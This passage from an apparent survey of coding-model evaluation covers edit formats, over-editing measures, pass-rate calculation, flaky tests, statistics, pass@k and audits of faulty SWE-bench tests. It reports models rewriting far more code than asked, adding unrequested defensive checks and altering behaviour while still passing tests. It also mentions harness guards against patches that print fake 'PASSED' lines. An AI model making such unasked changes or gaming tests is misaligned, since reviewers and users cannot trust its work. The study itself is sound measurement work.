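They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on this data, then fine-tuned it on the steps of a simplified Agentless pipeline. It solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 17.6% for the same base model given only the fine-tuning. The share of valid patches rose from 81.8% to 95.2%. The model also got better at finding the right lines, so the notation accounts for only part of the gain.

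A smaller experiment on the Python data isolates that part better. Training on search/replace blocks gave 27.8% on Verified and 22.3% on SWE-bench Lite, while training on the same pull requests as unified diffs gave 24.4% and 19.1%. The gap of about three points is believable but modest. It may partly reflect the fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer in search/replace blocks, so a model that had learned from unified diffs would have had to switch formats.

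The results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show how much the edit format can distort a score. The standard chat version produced valid patches for only 5.7% of Verified and solved 2.4%. After the fine-tuning alone, the base version produced valid patches for 80.1% and solved 14.2%. Its accuracy at choosing files was only slightly higher (61.3% against 57.6%), so most of the improvement probably came from producing valid patches.

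### Rewriting more than the bug requires

An edit can apply cleanly and pass every test but still change far more code than it needs to. Someone then has to review all of it, and the unnecessary changes may break behaviour that no test covers.

To measure this, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 correct Python functions, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The smallest repair is therefore known, and in half the tasks it changes a single token. Here a token is a name, operator, punctuation mark or similar unit of Python. The measure is

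*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

where *C* is the faulty code, *M* the model's version and *G* the correct original. The distance *d* is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. An *E* of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to.

The faulty body of `slugify` has 16 tokens, and the fix deletes one of them, a distance of 1/16 or 0.06. Suppose a model also added a check that nobody asked for:

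```python
    if text is None:
        return ""
    return sep.join(text.lower().split())
```

The check adds seven tokens, so the distance is now 8/22, or 0.36, and *E* is 0.30, about the average for GPT-5.5. The table shows results for several models without extended reasoning, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with the added words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The averages for *E* include only repairs that passed the tests.

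| Model | Passed, plain request | *E*, plain request | Passed, asked to preserve code | *E*, asked to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.13 | 88.0% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 83.5% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 77.0% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 78.2% | 0.29 |

In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line error by deleting 5 lines and adding 60. Among the largest rewrites by five leading models, nearly two-thirds added defensive checks like the one above, and about as many solved the problem from scratch instead of repairing the existing code. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects, though the tests still passed.

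Across all 50 model settings, the extra words in the request cut the average *E* from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by about two points. Much of the rewriting is therefore default behavior that a user can discourage. The plain request's instruction to "fix and complete" the function may also have encouraged it.

The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and in 95% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the lower *E* easier to review. However, a valid repair can also have a high *E* because it differs from the known one. An annotator checked 100 repairs with a high *E* and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and four were unclear.

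*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) uses two other measures: precision, the share of a model's changed lines that were needed to fix the bugs, and recall, the share of the bugs that the model fixed. The `slugify` repair with the added check would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%, because only one of its three changed lines was necessary. To check each bug separately, the researchers combined the model's edit for that bug with the correct code for all the others and ran the tests.

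Their main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. Although the prompt asked for minimal changes, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 39.7% while passing the tests for 76.1% of the programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests for 75.7%, with a precision of 71.8%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers removed the programs that at least seven of their nine models repaired perfectly.

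They also tested newer models on 484 programs with longer bugs, nearly half of them in files from real repositories:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but made many more unnecessary changes. GPT-5.5 edited more broadly than Claude Opus 4.7 in both studies, even though they used different tasks and measures.

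Chai and colleagues gave models the tests and error messages, and up to three attempts at each of 500 programs from the main set. Pass rates rose, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. The agent Claude Code had the highest precision in this setting, at only about 50%.

A replace task can't measure unnecessary edits, because the answer can't contain changes outside the function and there is no old function body to preserve. A model that would have rewritten `strip_accents` and reordered the imports gets the same score as one that would have left them alone. The restriction can also rule out sensible changes, such as adding an import at the top of a file, which is partly why Soni and colleagues chose search/replace blocks. In a patch task, the diff records every change the model made, so researchers could use it to measure unnecessary edits, but the resolved rate depends only on whether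 the tests pass.

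## How pass rates are calculated

For each attempt at a patch task, a harness produces a list of test results, often dozens long. A benchmark's headline score reduces all of these lists to one percentage. The rules for this reduction can change a score by several points, and sometimes change which of two models ranks higher.

### The resolved rate

Suppose a benchmark has *N* patch tasks. For task *i*, let *Fᵢ* be the set of fail-to-pass tests and *Pᵢ* the set of required pass-to-pass tests. The result *rᵢ* is 1 if every test in both sets passes, and 0 otherwise. The resolved rate is the average result:

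*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *rᵢ*

A model that resolves 400 of 500 tasks therefore scores 80%.

Suppose the `slugify` task had two fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that passed both fail-to-pass tests and 39 of the 40 others would score zero, the same as an empty patch. SWE-bench's grading code labels a patch a partial success only if it passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, so this patch wouldn't qualify. Patches that do get the label still count as unresolved.

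This strictness makes sense for finished work, since a maintainer would rarely merge a fix that breaks an existing feature. It also means that a small grading rule can change whether a patch passes. If the test program skips a fail-to-pass test, the harness counts it as a failure, because otherwise a patch could succeed by making all of those tests skip. A skipped pass-to-pass test doesn't count against the patch. The harness reads results from the tests' printed output, and a patch could print its own "PASSED" lines, so the harness also checks the exit code, a number that shows whether the test program reported a failure.

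### Partial credit

A benchmark can instead score the share of tests that a solution passes. The researchers who built APPS, a 2021 set of programming exercises, reported this share alongside a strict score because models solved so few exercises completely. Chen and colleagues left out the share when they tested Codex on APPS.

On patch tasks, the share of all tests passed would be a misleading score. An empty patch for the `slugify` task would pass all 40 pass-to-pass tests and score 40 out of 42, or 95%. A useful partial score has to be based mainly on the fail-to-pass tests, with a deduction for any pass-to-pass tests the patch breaks.

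Even then, the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models attempt four tasks, each with four fail-to-pass tests, and neither model breaks anything:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass tests passed on each task | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| Resolved rate | 50% | 25% |
| Average share of fail-to-pass tests passed | 50% | 81% |
| Weighted score | 50% | 48% |

The last row weights each requirement, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does. The test for the reported bug is worth 70% of the task, and three tests of unusual inputs are worth 10% each. The only test Model B ever fails is the one for the reported bug, so the weighting puts Model A narrowly ahead again.

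Model A is the better choice for someone who wants finished fixes. Model B might save more time for a programmer who plans to complete the work by hand, but only if the missing part is easy to add, which test counts don't measure. Partial credit is most useful on very hard benchmarks, where it can separate models that all have resolved rates near zero. SWE-Nexus, for example, also measures how much of the missing behaviour a model recovers on unfinished tasks.

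### Attempts without a test result

Some attempts never reach grading because the agent submits nothing, the patch doesn't apply, or the tests run past the time limit. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists empty patches and errors separately from patches that failed their tests, but all of them count toward the total and lower the resolved rate.

A task also counts as failed when the testing environment breaks. The harness searches its logs and labels some failures as likely infrastructure failures, such as a container that didn't start or a machine that ran out of memory. It labels others as ambiguous, including timeouts and missing modules, because either the environment or the patch could be at fault. Researchers can use the labels to decide which tasks to check, but the labels don't change the score. Removing these tasks automatically could also remove failures caused by the patch, since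 a bad patch can use up all the memory too.

Results can depend on the machine running the evaluation. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, users can set the time limit for each task, and running too many evaluations in parallel slows them down. A slow but correct patch could therefore pass on an idle machine and time out on a busy one.

Missing submissions can have a large effect on a comparison. In nilenso's *Reference Tables*, an analysis of two models from 2025 on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 submitted no patch for 107 tasks:

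| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 730 | 730 |
| No patch submitted | 12 | 107 |
| Resolved | 319 | 265 |
| Resolved, as a share of all tasks | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| Resolved, as a share of submitted patches | 44.4% | 42.5% |

The gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.9 if only submitted patches count. AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* describes a harness that reports pass rates over all tasks and over submitted patches. The first is the better guide to how often a user would get a working fix. The second can overstate the ability of an agent that gives up on hard tasks, but a large difference between the two is a reason to check the limits the evaluator set on time, cost and prompt length.

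Set-up failures during a benchmark's construction remove tasks before any model attempts them, so no model loses points for those tasks. When Vergopoulos and colleagues built SWEE-Bench, SetupAgent failed to recreate the environment for 602 of 2,115 pull requests, even though it had already succeeded on another version of each project.

### Tests that pass only sometimes

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next on the same code. The result might depend on the time of day, a network connection or the order in which other tests ran. Under all-or-nothing scoring, even rare random failures can noticeably lower the pass rate. If each of the 51 pass-to-pass tests in a typical SWE-bench task failed at random once in 1,000 runs, about 5% of correct patches would count as unresolved. A flaky fail-to-pass test can also pass by chance, so that a wrong patch counts as resolved.

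Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, found unstable tests while measuring how fast correct patches run, which required running the same test many times. They kept only tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, which left 345 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 287 of 500 from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark with newer issues. The test would not run repeatedly in 52 of the Verified tasks (15%) and 35 of the SWE-bench-Live tasks (12%).

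Those figures are best read as upper limits on the share of flaky fail-to-pass tests. Some of the tests were unstable even in an ordinary run, for instance because they needed an outside service that the researchers couldn't reach. But others failed only because an earlier run in the same process had left files or database rows behind, which wouldn't happen in a harness that runs the tests once in a clean container. Peng and colleagues did not check the pass-to-pass tests, which are far more numerous.

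Benchmark builders can run the reference solution several times and drop any test whose result changes, but this won't catch every flaky test. A test that is stable on the builder's machine can apparently be flaky on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the flakiness of 137 Python tests that an earlier study had identified as flaky. On different hardware, only 62 gave varying results, and another 61 passed every time, in up to 100 runs each.

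### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with perfectly stable tests, a score is only an estimate of how well a model would do on similar tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* on *N* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

A pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

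Suppose a second model scores 82%. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points. Because they attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison is possible, and it uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Tasks that both solved or both failed give no information about which model is better.

Say there are 60 of these, and the second model solved 35 of them and the first 25. That produces the 2-point gap. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so the test statistic is

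*z* = (35 − 25)/√(35 + 25) ≈ 1.3

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when *z* is at least about 2. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large between a fifth and a quarter of the time. But if the models had disagreed on only 20 tasks, 15 to 5, the same 2-point gap would give a *z* of 2.2, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone, so researchers need to publish the result for every task.

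*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

The 1.8-point figure above is probably also too small, because its calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. A model that is good at editing Django code, for example, is likely to do better on many SWE-bench Verified tasks. A clustered standard error accounts for this correlation between related tasks.

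### Running the same agent again

An agent's results can also vary between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running three open models with two scaffolds on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested each combination at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token) and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times.

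The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with one scaffold. An increase from 29% to 32% might therefore be due only to variation between runs.

Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory choose the same tokens every time. Tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks highest, and that change can affect an agent's later steps because they build on earlier ones. In one Django task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

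A temperature of 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, though Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking uses a temperature of 0 for every model that supports it, so the ranking may understate what some models can do.

The most direct remedy is to average several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With typical variation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs, a 2-point improvement nine, and a 1-point improvement 36. Models that score near 100% may need fewer runs, because they have fewer tasks that could pass on one run and fail on another.

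Running the same tasks more times is no substitute for adding tasks, because it can't show whether a model would keep its lead on different ones. Ten runs on 500 tasks give 5,000 results, but a task that is hard on the first run will probably be hard on the other nine too. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated attempts at the same task.

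### Estimating pass@k

Repeated attempts can also answer a different question: how often would at least one of *k* attempts succeed? Researchers call this pass@k. For a task with *n* attempts, of which *c* pass, the estimate that Chen and colleagues introduced with HumanEval is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. The benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over all its tasks.

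If 3 of 10 attempts at a task pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The formula averages over all 252 possible groups of five from the ten attempts. Making exactly five attempts and checking whether any passed would be simpler and also right on average, but noisier, because one lucky attempt would decide the whole task. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

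Another shortcut is to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ from the observed success rate of 0.30, which gives 0.83. Its estimates are too low on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, so its true pass@2 is 75%. In two attempts, it gets no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages exactly 75%.

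The formula still needs *n* to be well above *k*. With 10 attempts and 3 passes, pass@8 is exactly 1 because any eight of the ten attempts must include a pass, but a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all eight attempts about 6% of the time.

The best sampling temperature also depends on *k*. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes a typical answer worse but makes the set of answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right.

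### The best attempt and the chosen attempt

A pass@k score for a large *k* can be much higher than a user's actual success rate, because a task counts as solved if any of the *k* attempts passes the hidden tests. A user who receives five patches may not know which one works. Some systems, including Agentless, therefore use a selector, which picks one attempt without using the hidden tests.

Chen and colleagues measured all three quantities on HumanEval with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. A single answer was correct for 37.7% of the problems. When the model wrote 100 answers and the researchers picked the one with the highest average token probability, that answer was correct for 44.5%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 77.5%, so picking by token probability achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

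Selectors for patches still bring modest gains. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task. These models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The selector, part of a system called Risa, records which sub-networks the model uses at the least predictable parts of each patch, then chooses the patch whose pattern best matches those of the other patches. It raised the average resolved rate from 44.9% for a random choice to 48.2%. Choosing the patch whose changed lines overlapped most with the others did almost as well, at 48.0%.

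Bjarnason and colleagues also report pass^k, which is how often all *k* attempts succeed, and estimate it as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). This measure matters to someone who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work each time.

| Model and scaffold | All five attempts succeed | One attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
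| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Comparing scores from different columns can badly distort a result. Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 29 points when both models get one attempt, but by only 11 points when its single-attempt score is compared with DeepSWE-preview's best-of-five score.

An agent's pass rate can stay steady across runs even when it solves different tasks in each one. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of the agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

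### Counting different repairs

Pass@k gives five copies of the same fix the same score as five different fixes. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, propose counting the distinct successful results in a set of attempts. This measure would suit an engineer who wants to compare several working repairs before choosing one.

Their measure, validated task coverage, covers five kinds of work, including the repair of 230 security flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go repositories. For each flaw, an agent can read and edit the code but can't run it. The harness tests whether each patch removes the flaw, then groups the successful patches by the set of functions they change. If *n_t* of the *n* attempts produce repair *t*, the expected number of distinct repairs in *k* attempts is

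Σ [1 − C(*n* − *n_t*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)]

with one term for each distinct repair. If there is only one way to succeed, this is the same as pass@k.

Suppose again that 3 of 10 attempts pass, and that two of them change only `slugify` while the third changes both `slugify` and `page_url`. Five attempts would then produce an average of 0.78 + 0.50 = 1.28 distinct repairs.

Le Bronnec and Yokota tested 24 set-ups, each combining one of four models with particular settings, and made 20 attempts per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 58.8%. The GLM-4.7 set-up with the highest coverage succeeded 49.3% of the time, but produced an average of 2.04 distinct repairs in ten attempts, compared with 1.54 for DeepSeek. None of the five best set-ups for one attempt was among the five best for ten. Showing an agent its earlier patches and asking for a different one reduced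 the number of distinct repairs in all eight set-ups where this was tried, by 11.5% on average.

The result depends heavily on what counts as distinct. DeepSeek produced more textually different passing patches than GLM-4.7 (5.0 against 4.7 in ten attempts), but its patches changed the same functions more often. Two different ways of fixing `slugify` would count as one repair, while the patch that also changed `page_url` would count as a new repair even if that second change did nothing useful. Some of GLM-4.7's lead could therefore come from unnecessary edits. Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that their grouping is based on where a patch changes the code and doesn't measure whether it uses a different strategy.

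## Tests that accept wrong code or reject correct code

All of these measures, from the resolved rate to validated task coverage, treat the test results as correct. But tests can accept wrong code, which raises a model's score, or reject correct code, which lowers it.

The `slugify` task could suffer from either error. Suppose a model fixed the double hyphen like this:

```python
    return sep.join(text.lower().replace("  ", " ").split(" "))
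```

The `replace` call turns two spaces into one, so `test_repeated_spaces` passes. But it turns three spaces into two, which still produces a double hyphen. Neither test uses three spaces, so the benchmark counts the task as solved. Conversely, if the developers had put their fix in a new function called `clean_spaces` and tested that function directly, a model that corrected `slugify` itself would have failed despite solving the user's problem.

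How much these errors matter depends on the model. If its code is correct on a share *q* of the tasks, and the tests accept a share *a* of correct attempts and reject a share *r* of wrong ones, its score is

*S* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

If a benchmark's tests accept 95% of correct attempts and reject 80% of wrong ones, a model that is right on 20% of the tasks scores 35%, and one that is right on 90% scores 87.5%. The errors shrink the gap between the two models from 70 percentage points to 52.5. Accepting wrong code helps weak models most, because they write more of it, while rejecting correct code mainly lowers the scores of strong models. In practice, error rates differ between tasks and between models, so test errors can also change the ranking.

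### Wrong code that passes

Developers usually write a test to confirm their own fix, and may not think of the ways someone else could get it wrong. In one SWE-bench task, from the plotting library seaborn, a user wanted a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. In the developers' test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it would fail whenever a row was missing only one of the two values.

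In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tests that accept wrong code by having GPT-4o write extra tests. They ran these on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had missed something. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Because the two sets overlap, this amounts to 36 different tasks.

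They also found faults in the parser, the part of the harness that reads results from the tests' printed output. For example, when a Django test's name and result appeared on separate lines, the parser could record a line of description as the name. Correcting the parser exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as passes.

Using the new tests and parser together, the researchers found 345 such patches. The corrections changed the rank of 18 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%). Some changes were slight. On Verified, for example, the second-place agent moved into a tie for first. The scores were close enough that errors in a small share of the tasks could reorder the entries.

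UTBoost can find a weak test only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE, which avoids this limit by making its own wrong patches from the reference solution.

One example is a Django task about `escape()`, which converts characters that have a special meaning in web pages into codes. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links and has to convert the codes back before it processes an address. The issue called for a change to the output of `escape()`, and the developers changed both functions so that they still matched. An agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, which left `urlize()` looking for the old codes. Trae's patch passed because the developers' test called only `escape()`.

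PROBE finds the gap by changing the `urlize()` part of the reference solution and running the original tests. The faulty version passes, which shows that no test checks that part of the fix. A language model then writes a test that runs an address through both functions and checks the final link. The reference solution passes this test, but the faulty version and Trae's patch both fail it. PROBE didn't need Trae's patch to write the test.

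PROBE creates some of its faulty versions using 32 fixed kinds of edit, such as changing `>` to `>=` or making a condition always false. GPT-5-mini writes the others, with instructions to imitate a plausible developer mistake. After PROBE discarded duplicates and versions that behaved the same as the original, 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had at least one faulty version that passed every test.

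That figure overstates the practical problem. GPT-5-mini could see the tests and was told to write versions likely to pass them, whereas an agent never sees the hidden tests. Some surviving versions may also have been acceptable alternatives. PROBE kept a new test only if a surviving version failed it and the reference solution still passed it after being rewritten without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables. It produced 1,014 such tests for 211 tasks, or 42% of the benchmark. Adding these tests lowered the resolved rates of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, which is better evidence of how much wrong code had been passing.

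In a sample of 77 tasks with surviving versions, the most common fault was testing too few inputs, which occurred in 56% of the tasks. For example, a fix to Django's handling of encrypted database connections covered several settings, but the test used only one. In 19%, the tests skipped part of the code that the fix changed, and in 17% they checked too little of the result.

Another method, SWE-ABS, had a larger effect. Its extra tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which changed the rank of all 30. But new tests can also reject correct patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers inspected their tests before the main evaluation and found that some tests in 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests. Even so, some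 of the rejected patches may be correct and differ from the developers' code only in ways the issue allows.

### Correct code that fails

Developers' own tests often have the same fault. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch can produce the right diagrams and still fail, because Python can't load the test file without that function. The SWE-bench team had tried to discard tasks that required new names, and three developers had reviewed this one during OpenAI's 2024 screening, but neither check removed it.

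Tests can also check behaviour that the task never mentions. A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three. SWE-bench is supposed to give the model the text of every issue that a pull request resolves, but this task includes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem described and failed the tests for the other two.

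OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, such as the name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

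The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where unfair tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks in the same way. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, and faulty tasks could have accounted for many of those.

Tests that reject correct code don't set a firm limit on SWE-bench Verified scores, because a model can guess a missing detail or may have seen the fix in training. OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen fixes in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

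*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests in any of the 500 tasks. Each model received a task's description and tests, and the tests counted as too strict only if both models flagged them. In one Django task, a date-entry field crashes when someone submits a huge number. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, although the issue doesn't specify a return value. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

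The two models flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and only 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, so the models are probably less accurate on borderline ones. They flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested the explanation more directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, requiring that the unfixed code still fail and the reference solution still pass. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but broken no pass-to-pass tests, and 61% passed the looser tests. As a control, they had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed.

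The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests rejected correct code. If every newly passing patch counted, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because some of the loosened tests accept wrong code. For example, one pylint test now accepts the path `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The model that loosened the tests had also helped flag them, so the flagging and loosening aren't fully independent.

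Unfair tests seem to be more common in collections that nobody has screened. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited *SWE-Gym*, a set of patch tasks for training agents, by having agents write alternative fixes and running the tests on them. It concluded that the tests rejected correct patches in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). Running an actual fix gives stronger evidence than judging the tests by reading them, but a model still has to decide whether the fix is correct. The two kinds of model used in the audit disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

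Unfair tests don't always change a ranking. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark made of chains of dependent tasks. Of its 98 graded stages, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. But removing the affected tests didn't change the ranking, probably because most agents had lost points on the same tests.

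Ding also checked four other benchmarks and found that the problem depended on how the tasks were made. It affected at least a third of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### The dispute over SWE-bench Pro

Each SWE-bench Pro task includes a problem statement, a list of requirements, and the names and signatures of any new functions that the tests call. The requirements and signatures should have prevented some of the faults above, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

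OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives the reasons. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In the first, agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

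The faults were of four kinds: tests that required unstated details, descriptions that left out behaviour the tests checked, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little of the requested change. The two reviews differed most on the last kind, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The true figure could be even higher, because a filter that looks for suspicious failures can miss tasks that models pass too easily.

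A model can still pass a broken task. The best score on the public tasks had already reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete code, or the model may have guessed or memorized what the strict tests required.

Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, released a revised version in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) largely confirm that the original had serious problems. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table groups the faulty tasks by their main fault.

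| Fault | Effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Correct code fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct code fails | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or container | Correct code fails | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | Task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | Incomplete code passes | 1 | 33 |
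| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

About half of the 480 tasks in the total, which is 66% of the benchmark, had faults in the grading software or container, which OpenAI's four categories don't cover. Excluding those and the "other" row leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's 30%, though the two teams may not have counted the same tasks.

The engineers' main rule for repairing tasks was that the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the original instructions led two agents to report an application as "Sample.app", while the test required "Sample". The repaired instructions state that ".app" should be removed. When the tests were wrong or too weak, the engineers nearly always discarded the task.

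After one engineer corrected a task, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. Dan and colleagues kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for tests that reject correct code, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch wrong code.

Eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the revised benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, so few of the remaining tests can be rejecting its correct code, but the benchmark now has limited ability to distinguish the best models. The audit may have helped Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 a little, because Scale AI used their failed attempts to find suspicious tasks. It was less likely to find unfair tests that only other models failed.

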